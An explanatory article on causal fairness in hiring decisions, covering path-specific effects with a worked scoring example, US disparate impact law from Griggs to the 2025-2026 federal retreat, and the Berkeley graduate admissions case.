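# Deciding Which Causal Pathways an AI Decision System May Use

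## What it means to permit a causal pathway

A hiring score is a number that software gives each job applicant to help an employer choose whom to interview. An applicant's race or sex can affect that number by several routes. The software may score applicants higher for more years of paid work, and women who take time out to raise children have fewer. It may score some addresses higher than others, and residential segregation ties address to race. It may also use race or sex directly as an input. Race and sex are protected attributes, which means the law restricts decisions based on them, but neither the law nor most people treat all of these routes alike.

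Causal fairness is a field of statistics and machine learning whose methods measure how much of a difference in scores passes through each causal pathway. Before anyone can use those measurements to call a score fair, a person or an institution has to decide which pathways are permitted, meaning that their influence on the decision counts as legitimate, and which are barred. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, see this requirement as a strength of the causal approach because it makes the value judgment explicit.

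### Graphs, confounders and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, each running from a claimed cause to its claimed effect. A pathway is a chain of arrows from the protected attribute to the decision, for instance from race to address to hiring score. Address is a mediator here because it lies between the two ends of the pathway. An arrow straight from race to the score is the direct pathway. Omitting an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one. As Plečko and Bareinboim explain in *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), a drawn arrow only allows for an effect, which may be zero, while a missing arrow rules one out.

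A confounder is a variable that is correlated with the protected attribute but not caused by it, and that also affects the outcome. Confounders can hide discrimination completely. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) describe a hypothetical pool of job applicants in a state that forbids discrimination over past convictions. Half the applicants are men, and 99% of the men have a conviction, compared with 1% of the women. The employer hires 6% of the men with a conviction and 20% of the men without one. For women, the rates are 1% and 5%. Overall, the employer hires 5.95% of applicants with a conviction and 5.15% of those without, which looks even-handed. But if convictions were distributed at random, the employer would hire 3.5% of applicants with a conviction and 12.5% of those without. Sex is the confounder, because nearly all the applicants with a conviction are men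 and the employer favours men.

Handing out convictions at random is an intervention, which means setting a variable to a chosen value from outside and letting everything downstream respond. Observing people who already have that value can give the opposite answer, as the example shows.

### Effects along chosen pathways

Let X be the protected attribute, coded 0 for one group and 1 for the other. Let Y be the score and M the mediators, taken together. Y(1) is the score that a given applicant would get if an intervention set X to 1, and Y(0) the score if it set X to 0. Statisticians call these potential outcomes, since only one of the two ever happens to any applicant. In the same way M(0) stands for the values that the mediators would take with X set to 0. The two can be nested: Y(1, M(0)) is the score with X set to 1 while the mediators stay where they would have been with X at 0. Pearl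 (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses these pieces to define three quantities, which researchers usually average over all applicants:

$$\text{total effect} = Y(1) - Y(0)$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y(1, M(0)) - Y(0)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = Y(0, M(1)) - Y(0)$$

Pearl illustrates these effects with hiring, where men are group 0 and women are group 1. The direct effect is the change in men's hiring if employers treated men's applications as though they came from women. The indirect effect is the change if men had women's qualifications but employers still treated them as men. Pearl ties the direct effect to a 1996 ruling in which an appeals court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of another race "and everything else had been the same."

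All this assumes that it makes sense to talk of setting somebody's race, which Mitchell and colleagues report is disputed. Pearl accepts a phrase like "if they had been white" without asking how the change would come about, whereas the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins want a well-defined intervention, such as changing the name on a résumé. The choice affects which effects of race a study can measure. Changing the name doesn't change the applicant's years of experience, so a name-swapping experiment can detect an employer who reacts directly to race but misses any earlier effect of race on the applicant's experience.

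The indirect effect is too coarse for sorting pathways. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, point out that it lumps acceptable and discriminatory influence together. The path-specific effect is the part of the attribute's effect that travels along chosen pathways only. Write π for the chosen set of pathways:

$$\text{path-specific effect along } \pi = Y(1 \text{ along } \pi,\ 0 \text{ elsewhere}) - Y(0)$$

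Every arrow on a chosen pathway carries the value it would if X were 1, and every other arrow carries the value it would if X were 0.

Strictly speaking, one permits a pathway rather than a variable. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler et al., 2022) includes a causal graph of college admissions in which race affects educational opportunity, and opportunity affects test scores both by preparing students better for college and by other means, such as access to test coaching. An admissions committee might permit the first pathway and bar the second. Both run through the test score, so deleting the score from the file would block both pathways. To isolate the barred pathway, one recalculates the test score with the other group's opportunities but the applicant's own preparation, then recalculates the decision with the new score and the applicant's own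 race.

### A worked example

Suppose a company's software scores applicants on two things besides the protected attribute X. E is years of experience. A is a neighbourhood marker, equal to 1 for one side of town and 0 for the other. The equations are:

$$E = 4 + 2X$$

$$A = X$$

$$Y = 50 + 3E + 4A + X$$

An applicant with X = 0 has 4 years of experience, lives on side 0 and scores 50 + 12 = 62. An applicant with X = 1 has 6 years, lives on side 1 and scores 50 + 18 + 4 + 1 = 73. The total effect of X is 11 points.

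Now switch on one pathway at a time. Give the first applicant the 6 years of experience that would go with X = 1, change nothing else, and the score is 68, so 6 points travel through experience. Change only the neighbourhood marker and the score is 66, a difference of 4. Change only X where it enters the scoring formula directly, and the score is 63, a difference of 1. How much of the 11 points is objectionable depends on what somebody has permitted:

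| Permitted pathways | Barred pathways | Barred effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | Experience, neighbourhood, direct | 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 |
| Experience | Neighbourhood, direct | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Experience, neighbourhood | Direct | 1 |

The applicants, the scores and the equations are the same in every row. If the company collected ten million more records, the 6, the 4 and the 1 would not change, and the company still could not tell from the records which row to choose.

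Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, write the choice of which pathways to permit as a list of 0s and 1s, one entry per pathway, with 1 for permitted. They call the permitted pathways the business-necessity set, a term borrowed from employment law. Three pathways make eight possible lists, and most practical positions permit some pathways but not others. Permitting no pathways leads to statistical parity, where the score carries no information about the protected attribute. Permitting all of them leads to predictive parity, where, among people with the same score, the attribute gives no further information about the real outcome, such as how well they do the job.

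The parts add up to 11 only because every equation here is a plain sum. Suppose each year of experience earns 3 points for group 0 and 4 points for group 1. The total effect rises to 17, but switching on the pathways one at a time gives 6, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. The other 2 points appear only when the longer experience and the higher rate occur together. If the pathway through experience is permitted, an auditor who switches on the barred pathways finds a barred effect of 9, while one who subtracts the permitted effect from the total finds 11. A similar ambiguity arises when mediators affect each other. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026), a test of how language models score résumés, handles this by averaging over the two possible orders of switching, which is a reasonable convention.

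### Three disagreements

People who argue about whether a score discriminates may disagree about the causal graph, the size of an effect, or which pathways to permit.

An analyst can permit a pathway without meaning to, just by the direction of an arrow in the causal graph. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) give zip code as an example of a confounder, something that race does not cause, while Yu and colleagues treat an applicant's address as a mediator, something that race may influence. If we redraw the worked example with neighbourhood as a confounder, so that some piece of local history lies behind both race and neighbourhood, the 4 neighbourhood points are no longer part of the effect of X. The total effect is now 7, although the gap between the groups is still 11. Mitchell and colleagues note that causal definitions of fairness generally permit this kind of influence because it is not an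 effect of race, while researchers on health disparities count it. The analyst cannot detect the mistake from the size of the gap because, as Plečko and Bareinboim show, purely statistical measures cannot distinguish one mechanism from another, even with unlimited data.

People who agree on the graph can still disagree about the size of the effect along each pathway. In the worked example A always equals X, so an outside auditor who has only the applicants' records cannot tell how the last 5 points divide between neighbourhood and the direct pathway. A split of 4 and 1 fits the records, and so does 0 and 5. Someone with access to the software can quickly find the split by scoring an invented applicant with X = 1 and A = 0. Real cases are messier and need proper estimation methods, but better access or better data can narrow this sort of dispute. The split matters more if the neighbourhood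 is permitted, because it then determines whether the company has a problem, whereas if the neighbourhood is barred, the barred effect is 5 points under any split.

An employer and a critic can accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether to permit the pathway through experience. The employer will say that experience predicts who does the job well, and that employers aren't responsible for what happened to applicants before they applied. The critic will reply that other employers' discrimination helped to produce the gap in experience, and that a score which rewards experience passes the harm along. They disagree about whether a decision-maker is responsible for disadvantages that it inherits but did not create. Mitchell and colleagues make the general point that more data do not resolve conflicts between goals. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026)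 warn against confusing this kind of disagreement with doubt about a missing confounder or the direction of an arrow. They observe that the same variable may be a legitimate mediator in one account and a proxy for accumulated disadvantage in another.

Whether a pathway should be permitted can also depend on the job. In Nabi and Shpitser's example, men and women score differently on a physical fitness test, which may be a fair requirement for a construction worker but not for an accountant.

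### Who might decide

Technical papers mostly take the classification as given. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, removes the effects of a protected attribute from generated outcomes but allows "business-necessity" exceptions for selected pathways. When papers do name a decider, they differ. Plečko and Bareinboim's 2023 paper gives the task to the system designer, then adds that societal consensus and legal requirements usually fix the answer. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) leaves it to institutions. The plausible candidates are these:

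- **The developer** knows the software best, but may sell the same product to a builder and to an accounting firm. Yu and colleagues, in the developer's or auditor's position, permit education and experience and bar name and address, and they acknowledge that other groupings are possible.
- **The deploying organisation** knows the job. It also gains from a generous list, since each pathway it permits lowers the discrimination it has to report.
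- **A regulator** can set one rule for a whole industry. The best-known US guideline in hiring, which compares groups' selection rates and treats a ratio below 80% as a warning sign, does not address pathways at all.
- **A legislature** can permit or bar a pathway by name. In the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare, § 2000e–2*, part of the employment law known as Title VII, Congress shields most rules against hiring current users of illegal drugs, whatever their effect on a protected group, unless the employer means to discriminate. It even permits the direct pathway for sex, religion and national origin where the attribute is a genuine requirement of the job. Race is not on that list.
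- **A court** rules afterwards, on the practice that the parties bring to it. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had thrown out a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did better on it. The Court held that the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for believing that using the results would have made it liable.
- **The affected people** bear the result and seldom see the graph. Under Title VII they usually enter as complainants, after the decision.

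US employment discrimination law has two main theories, disparate treatment and disparate impact. A disparate treatment claim alleges that an employer made a decision because of a protected attribute. Plečko and Bareinboim match this theory to the direct pathway, because it compares the applicant with a similar person outside the protected group. A disparate impact claim alleges that a neutral practice harms a protected group disproportionately without adequate justification, whether or not anyone intended the harm. This theory mainly concerns indirect pathways, which an employer may defend as a business necessity under a three-step test. However, the legal theories correspond only loosely to the causal pathways. Nilforoshan and colleagues interpret causal limits on both direct and indirect influence as a version of disparate treatment.

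## Griggs v. Duke Power: how courts test a neutral job requirement

The disparate impact theory grew out of a dispute at a power station in North Carolina. Until 1965 the Duke Power Company employed black workers there only in its Labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. Since 1955 it had required a high school diploma for most of the better jobs. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it also began requiring new employees to pass a general intelligence test and a mechanical comprehension test for any job outside Labor. It soon let existing employees without a diploma transfer to the better jobs if they passed both tests. The company set the pass marks near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of them would have failed. Thirteen black employees sued.

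The U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) cites 1960 census data showing that 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of black men. It also cites a finding from a separate case by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, that 58% of white candidates and 6% of black candidates passed a set of tests that included both of Duke Power's. Neither figure came from the plant, and the Court did not insist on one that did.

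On a causal graph, the disputed pathway runs from race to schooling, from schooling to the diploma and the test scores, and from those to the job. Chief Justice Warren Burger described much the same chain when he wrote that black workers had long received an inferior education in segregated schools. The direct pathway was no longer at issue, because the lower courts had found that the company did not adopt the requirements in order to discriminate. The company also paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school.

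The employees won anyway, by 8 votes to 0. Whatever its motives, an employer whose requirement excludes black applicants at a higher rate has to show that the requirement has a "manifest relationship" to the job. Duke Power could not show this, as it had never studied whether diplomas or test scores were related to job performance. A vice-president testified only that the company expected the requirements to improve the general quality of its workforce. Employees who had neither finished high school nor taken the tests were doing the work well and winning promotion in the departments where the requirements applied.

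Duke Power could not defend itself solely by arguing that the disadvantage began in the schools, but the Court did not bar the pathway through schooling either. An employer may use a requirement that passes on such a disadvantage if it proves that the requirement measures something the job needs.

### How the burden of proof moved, 1975 to 1991

The Court closely examined such proof in Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody (1975). A paper mill had hired an industrial psychologist shortly before trial to check whether its employment tests predicted job performance. The Court found the study inadequate. Supervisors had ranked workers against each other without a clear standard, and the tests predicted performance in only some groups of jobs. The psychologist had also studied experienced white workers, while the mill gave the tests to applicants who were younger, mostly inexperienced and often black.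 The Court added that even if an employer proves a test is job related, workers can still win by showing that another method would serve the employer's legitimate interests with a smaller racial effect.

Connecticut v. Teal (1982) concerned state employees who had to pass a written exam to become supervisors. Black candidates failed it far more often than white candidates. The state then promoted so many of the black candidates who had passed that black candidates had a higher overall promotion rate than white candidates. It argued that this final result was a defence. The Court disagreed by 5 to 4, because Title VII protects individuals, and the overall result does not help someone the exam had already eliminated. In causal terms, the Court did not let an opposite effect at a later stage offset the effect of race through the exam. Anyone who measured only the total effect would have missed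 the claim. This is probably the Title VII case closest to path-specific analysis.

Clara Watson, a black bank teller in Texas, challenged promotion decisions that involved no test. Her supervisors, all white, used their own judgment and had no written criteria. The federal government wanted the Court to exempt subjective decisions from disparate impact claims. The *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank and Trust Brief Amici Curiae*, a submission from outside parties, argued against the exemption but conceded that the bank had refused black applicants only five promotions, too few to show a pattern. In Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust (1988), the Court refused the exemption. With it, an employer could have escaped liability by replacing its test with an interview. Four justices also wanted to lighten the employer's burden of proof, and a majority adopted their position in 1989.

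Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio (1989) concerned an Alaskan salmon cannery where most of the cannery workers were non-white and most of the other workers were white. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department lawyers who advise federal agencies, describes the case in detail. The Court refused to infer discrimination from the contrast between the two groups of jobs and told the workers to identify the specific practice that produced it. It also held that an employer need only produce some evidence of a business justification, after which the workers must persuade the court that the justification fails. This matters most in close cases, because the side with the burden of persuasion loses when the evidence is evenly balanced.

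The Civil Rights Act of 1991 overturned the ruling on the burden of persuasion and put disparate impact into the text of Title VII for the first time. The employer must now "demonstrate" its justification, which the statute defines to include persuading the court. Plaintiffs must still single out a practice, but if the elements of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, a court may treat the whole process as one practice. A hiring score that blends hundreds of inputs may qualify for this exception, but it may not, because an auditor with access to the software can change one input at a time, which is impossible with a human interviewer. On less discriminatory alternatives, the Act refers back to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the Court decided Wards Cove.

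### What each side has to prove today

Burden shifting works differently under the two theories of discrimination:

| | Disparate impact | Disparate treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The worker begins by proving | that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups | basic facts that suggest discrimination: typically that the worker applied, was qualified and met with a refusal, and that the employer kept looking |
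| The employer must then | prove that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity | state a legitimate reason and offer some evidence of it |
| The worker can still win by | proving that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve it as well with less disparity | proving that the stated reason is a pretext for discrimination |

The steps for deciding a disparate treatment claim come from McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green (1973). Percy Green, a black mechanic, had lost his job at an aircraft maker in St. Louis and then joined a protest that blocked the roads to the plant. When he applied for an advertised job, the company turned him down, citing the protest. The Court held that stating this reason met the company's burden. Green then had to show that the reason was a pretext, for instance with evidence that the company had rehired white workers who had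 done something equally serious.

An employer accused of disparate treatment can therefore win with a foolish reason, as long as it is genuine and isn't race, while an employer accused of disparate impact has to show that its reason is a good one. *Disparate Impact Theory (1990)*, a law review article, connects disparate impact to an ideal of equal opportunity under which treating everybody alike may not be enough for equality. In terms of a causal graph, the parties to a disparate treatment case usually argue about whether the direct pathway exists, whereas the employer in a disparate impact case may admit that the pathway through its job requirement exists and argue that it is permitted.

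### The four-fifths rule

Courts need some way to decide how large a disparity has to be before the employer must justify itself. In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain a rule of thumb. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group, the agencies will generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. In Teal, 26 of the 48 black candidates passed the exam, as did 206 of the 259 white candidates:

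$$\frac{26}{48} = 54.2\% \qquad \frac{206}{259} = 79.5\% \qquad \frac{54.2}{79.5} = 68\%$$

The exam's ratio falls well short of 80%. Black candidates did better in the final promotions. The state promoted 11 black candidates (22.9%) and 35 white candidates (13.5%), so the white rate was 59% of the black rate. In Griggs, the black rate was 35% of the white rate for the diploma requirement and 10% for the test.

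The rule works badly for small groups. Suppose 3 of 5 black candidates pass a test, along with 21 of 26 white candidates. The ratio is 74%, but if one more black candidate had passed, it would be 99%. Courts therefore also look at how easily chance could produce the gap, and they often want a difference of at least two or three standard deviations. The gap in the Teal exam was about 3.8 standard deviations.

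### Validating a test

An employer that has to justify a disparity usually does so through validation, which means collecting evidence that a test measures something the job requires. The Uniform Guidelines recognise three kinds. For content validity, the employer shows that the test is a sample of the work itself, such as a typing test for a typist. For construct validity, the employer shows that the test measures a trait, such as leadership, and that the trait matters for the job. For criterion-related validity, the most statistical of the three, the employer compares people's scores with some later measure of how well they work.

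Suppose a company gives a test to 200 new workers but hires them all regardless of score. A year later, supervisors rate 100 of them as good. Of the 100 workers with the higher scores, 65 are good, compared with 35 of the 100 with the lower scores. Because both splits are even, the correlation is just the difference between the two proportions:

$$0.65 - 0.35 = 0.30$$

Personnel psychologists would call this a useful test. A company that hired only from the top half would raise its share of good workers from 50% to 65%. It would also turn away 35 people who would have done the job well, and if black applicants score lower on average, a disproportionate number of those 35 may be black. Few companies hire everybody and wait a year, so many test their current staff instead. The mill in Albemarle did this, and its sample differed greatly from its applicants.

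A company can validate a test without knowing why one group scores lower on it, because validation measures only the correlation between scores and job performance. If the test is validated, the company may therefore use the pathway that runs from race through the test score, whatever caused the difference in scores, including segregated schools.

The correlation is also only as reliable as the measure of performance. If supervisors underrate black workers however well they work, a test that black applicants tend to fail will seem to predict performance better than it does. An analyst who draws a causal graph with an arrow from race to the supervisors' ratings can see that part of the correlation may come from the supervisors' bias, and can look for a measure they don't control, such as output or error rates.

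### Ricci and the risk of correcting a disparity

In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the city of New Haven had thrown out the results of its firefighter promotion exams because it feared a disparate impact suit. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58%), compared with 6 of 19 black candidates (32%) and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates (20%). The pass rate for black candidates was 54% of the rate for white candidates, and the rate for Hispanic candidates was 34% of it. A group of firefighters who expected promotion, nearly all of them white, then sued for disparate treatment.

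The firefighters won 5 to 4. The Court agreed that the disparity was large enough that the city had to justify its exams. But the city would have lost a disparate impact case only if the exams were not job related, or if it had refused an equally valid alternative with a smaller disparity, and the Court saw no strong evidence of either. The firm that wrote the exams had interviewed serving officers and ridden along with them to learn what the job involved. The Court therefore held that the city had discarded the results because of the race of the people who did well, and that fear of a lawsuit did not excuse this.

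Two pathways lead from race to the lost promotions, one through the exam scores and the other through the city's reaction to them, since officials looked at the racial make-up of the results before deciding whether to use them. Similarly, if an employer audits its hiring software, finds a barred effect and adds points for the disadvantaged group, it creates a new direct pathway. The 1991 Act also separately forbids employers to adjust test scores by race. The Court did say that an employer may consider how to make a test fair to all groups before giving it, so it is safer to remove a barred pathway at the design stage than after people have their results.

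### What has to cause what

A worker bringing a disparate impact claim must prove that the practice causes the disparity. The Court stressed this in a housing case, Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project (2015). A non-profit group in Dallas complained that the state gave too many of its tax credits for low-income housing to developments in black neighbourhoods and too few to developments in white suburbs. The Court held, by 5 to 4, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. It also imposed a "robust causality requirement". Plaintiffs must identify a policy that causes the statistical disparity, because defendants should not have to answer for "racial disparities they did not create".

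Causal fairness researchers ask something else, namely whether the protected attribute causes the decision. Let X be 1 for white men and 0 for black men, and let Y be 1 if a man is eligible for a job and 0 if he isn't. The two effects are:

$$\text{effect of the practice} = \text{gap with the rule} - \text{gap without the rule}$$

$$\text{effect of the attribute} = \text{average of } Y(1) - Y(0), \text{ with the rule in force}$$

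According to census figures, a diploma rule like Duke Power's makes 34% of white men and 12% of black men eligible, a gap of 22 percentage points. Without any rule, everybody is eligible and the gap is zero. The rule's effect is therefore 22 points, which a court can calculate without knowing why fewer black men had diplomas.

How much of the 22-point gap in finishing school counts as an effect of race depends on what caused the gap. Suppose that black families lived more often in poor rural counties where few boys of any race finished school, and that the analyst treats county as a confounder. Suppose also that 27% of the black men would have finished school if they had been white but had lived in the same counties as they actually did. The effect of race is then 15 points, and the other 7 come from where they lived. A causal fairness audit would count only the 15 points against the rule.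 A court would count all 22, so it would also hold the employer responsible for the effect of county, which most causal definitions of fairness allow.

A hiring process can also produce a racial disparity that no single requirement causes. Duke Power required new employees to have both a diploma and passing test scores. If exactly the same people met both requirements, dropping either one alone would not change who qualified, so neither would cause the disparity by itself, even though the effect of race would be just as large. The exception for inseparable elements might allow such a claim if a court treated the two requirements as one practice.

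The phrase about disparities that defendants "did not create" is ambiguous. On a strict reading, the employer must have created the difference in schooling, so Duke Power should have won, because it did not run North Carolina's segregated schools. A looser reading requires only that the employer's rule turned a difference in schooling into a difference in jobs, in which case Duke Power deserved to lose. The looser reading fits better, since the Court relied on Griggs in 2015 and gave no sign of wanting to overrule it. But a judge who favours the strict reading could reject most claims about inherited disadvantage without considering business necessity.

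### The federal retreat of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy". According to Retail Consumer Products Law's *FTC Updates* (2026), it directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as they could. The Justice Department began in December 2025 with its own regulations under Title VI, which forbids discrimination in federally funded programmes. On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that its guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional.

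The Office would keep disparate impact only as a way of detecting employers who probably meant to discriminate. Under its approach, an employer's requirement need only be "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose. Workers must show that the practice itself, rather than outside factors, caused the disparity, and that an equally effective alternative exists. The Office lists requirements that courts should presume to be job related, including aptitude tests and high school graduation, the two requirements that Duke Power failed to justify. It reconciles Griggs with this approach by citing signs of bad intent in the record, such as the segregated jobs and the new tests introduced on the day Title VII took effect. This is a fair point about Duke Power but a strained reading of the opinion, because the Court accepted the finding that the company had no discriminatory purpose and still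 ruled against it.

The EEOC has moved in the same direction. Its current enforcement plan gives priority to disparate treatment, according to AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action*. In July 2026 the commissioners voted 2 to 1 to propose ending a rule, in force since 1966, that requires larger employers to report their workers' race and sex by job category. Greene's *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (2026) reports that the agency called the data unnecessary for enforcement and suggested that collecting them might promote discrimination. By October the agency had sent the White House a proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The same month it withdrew its guidance on criminal background checks,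 though SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Hiring Guidance* (2026) notes that other federal, state and local hiring laws still matter.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, renounced disparate impact on 7 August 2026. Its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* adopts the executive order's view that the theory is "pernicious". The FTC also relaxed or changed obligations in earlier cases involving three car dealership businesses. It will still bring disparate treatment claims against lenders.

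How much an agency can undo depends on where the rule comes from. Congress never wrote disparate impact into Title VI, so the Justice Department could remove it from its own regulations without Congress. Title VII itself contains the three steps, so only Congress can repeal them, and only the courts can strike them down or reinterpret them. The Office's opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling or a statute, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out. Workers can still bring their own claims under Title VII and state law, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Housing claims also survive. Consumer Finance Monitor notes that neither the FTC's statement nor a recent change to the federal lending rule affects the decision in *Inclusive Communities*.

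The doctrine has relied on private suits before. The Griggs employees sued the company themselves, at a time when the EEOC had so little power that a critic called Title VII a "poor enfeebled thing", as Belton (2005) recalls in *Title VII at Forty*. Agencies can still make private suits harder, since they choose which complaints to investigate and which to take to court, and a rejected applicant who sees only a rejection email doesn't know how other applicants fared. Former agency leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), and an employer that relies on it could still lose to a private plaintiff. The Supreme Court has agreed to consider disparate impact evidence in a school admissions case, which could also affect employment law, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By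 Trump*.

### Arguments over the doctrine

The Office of Legal Counsel argues that disparate impact pushes employers to discriminate, because almost any requirement affects some group more than another and so exposes the employer to a claim. Defending a requirement is expensive. The Uniform Guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for a criterion-related study alone. The cheapest protection is to hire by race so that groups are selected at similar rates. The Office reasons that because the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, the government also may not pressure employers to do so. It also relies on Louisiana v. Callais, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court limited a similar results-based claim under the Voting Rights Act to cases that strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

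Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, answers in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that Title VII forbids only unjustified disparities and protects workers of every race and both sexes. In her view, Callais concerned deliberate racial line-drawing in elections, which has little to do with a race-neutral rule about job requirements. Her best example is a trucking company that refused to hire women as drivers because they failed a test. The company had no evidence that the test was related to the job, and many of the women had already done the same work successfully. The test was bad whether or not anyone could prove that the company disliked women drivers. This argument is even stronger for hiring software, which has no motive for a court to discover and can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain.

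The Office's worry about quotas is plausible, but its main example also shows the legal risk of adopting them. New Haven felt pressure to act on race, and it lost in court because it gave in. An employer that hires by quota today may avoid a disparate impact claim, but it exposes itself to a much more straightforward disparate treatment claim. The Office would reply that no employer should face such a choice. The opinion relies on legal argument and court cases rather than hiring data, so it doesn't show how often employers respond with quotas. Burrows says the doctrine led employers to replace arbitrary height rules and unnecessary degree requirements, but she doesn't give figures either.

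Both sides accept that an employer may use a requirement that the job needs, but they disagree about how much proof a court should demand. The amount of proof required largely determines who decides which pathways are permitted. If employers must produce a sound validation study, judges decide with the help of expert witnesses, and small firms may struggle to pay for one. If a requirement need only be rational or helpful, the employer decides in nearly every case. Duke Power might well have won under that standard, because its vice-president testified that diplomas and tests would improve the workforce.

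## Berkeley graduate admissions: whether choice of department is a permitted pathway

Duke Power's own requirements excluded people, but in university admissions some of the sorting happens before a committee reads any files, because applicants choose where to apply. In 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied for graduate study at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women, according to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*. Chance can't explain a gap that large among so many applicants.

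Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell, all at Berkeley, looked for the departments responsible. In a 1975 article in Science, they reported that few departments had a statistically significant gap between the sexes, and that about as many seemed to favour women as men. Women tended to apply to departments that rejected more applicants of either sex. After allowing for this, the researchers found a small bias in favour of women.

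Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the figures for the six largest departments, which received over a third of all applications:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
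| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four of the six departments, but at a much lower rate overall. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It happened because 51% of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants.

### The size of each pathway

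The usual causal graph for Berkeley has two pathways:

$$\text{sex} \rightarrow \text{department} \rightarrow \text{admission} \qquad \text{sex} \rightarrow \text{admission}$$

Department is the mediator. To measure the two pathways, one can take either sex's spread of applications across the six departments and apply either sex's admission rates to it:

| | Men's admission rates | Women's admission rates |
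|---|---|---|
| **Men's choice of departments** | 44.5% | 51.5% |
| **Women's choice of departments** | 30.3% | 30.3% |

The top left and bottom right figures are the observed ones, so the total effect of being a woman is a loss of 14.2 percentage points. If men had applied where women did but kept their own admission rates, they would have lost the same 14.2 points, which is the indirect effect. If men had kept their own choice of departments but been admitted at women's rates, they would have gained 7 points, which is the direct effect.

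The two effects don't add up to the total because the women's advantage was mostly in department A, where few women applied. The direct effect is 7 points in women's favour if departments are weighted by men's applications. It is zero if they are weighted by women's applications, because women's slightly lower admission rates in C and E then cancel out the advantage. Freedman and colleagues weight departments by both sexes' applications combined and get admission rates of 43% for women and 39% for men.

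Department choice lowered women's admission rate across these six departments by 14 percentage points relative to men's. That difference counts as bias only if department choice is a barred pathway. Otherwise, the departments show no overall bias against women.

An overall figure can still hide bias in a particular department. In Connecticut v. Teal, the Supreme Court refused to let a good overall result excuse an exam that had eliminated black candidates. By the same logic, a woman rejected by department E is not helped by department A's higher admission rate for women. The gaps in C and E are small enough to be chance, but the gap in A, at about four standard deviations, is too large for that.

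A higher admission rate for women also doesn't prove that a department favoured them. Pearl's textbook on causality adds applicants' career objectives and unrecorded aptitude to the graph of the Berkeley case. Suppose that 34% of the men who applied to department A were outstanding, compared with 94% of the women, because only very determined women applied there. Suppose also that the department admitted 95% of outstanding men and 45% of other men, but only 85% of outstanding women and 35% of other women. It would then have admitted 62% of the men and 82% of the women, as in the table, while discriminating against women at both levels of ability. The example is extreme, but the admissions figures alone can't rule it out.

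### Reasons to permit or bar the choice of department

No court ruled on the question. There doesn't seem to have been a lawsuit, although accounts of the Berkeley figures sometimes mention one. The nearest thing to a ruling was the 1975 article, in which three university employees judged the admissions committees by comparing men and women within departments.

The main reason to permit the pathway is that applicants chose their own departments. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, accept women's higher rejection rate on this ground, provided that applicants controlled the choice. They say that free will "overrides whatever possible cultural background conditions" led to the difference. Departments also made their decisions separately, and a history department can't admit someone who applied only to physics.

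Barring the pathway would also have been hard in practice. To match the men's admission rate without changing where anybody applied, the six departments would have had to admit about 260 more women. With a fixed number of places, they would have had to reject men to make room, which would have meant deciding partly by sex. New Haven lost in court for a similar reason after it threw out exam results because of the race of the people who did well.

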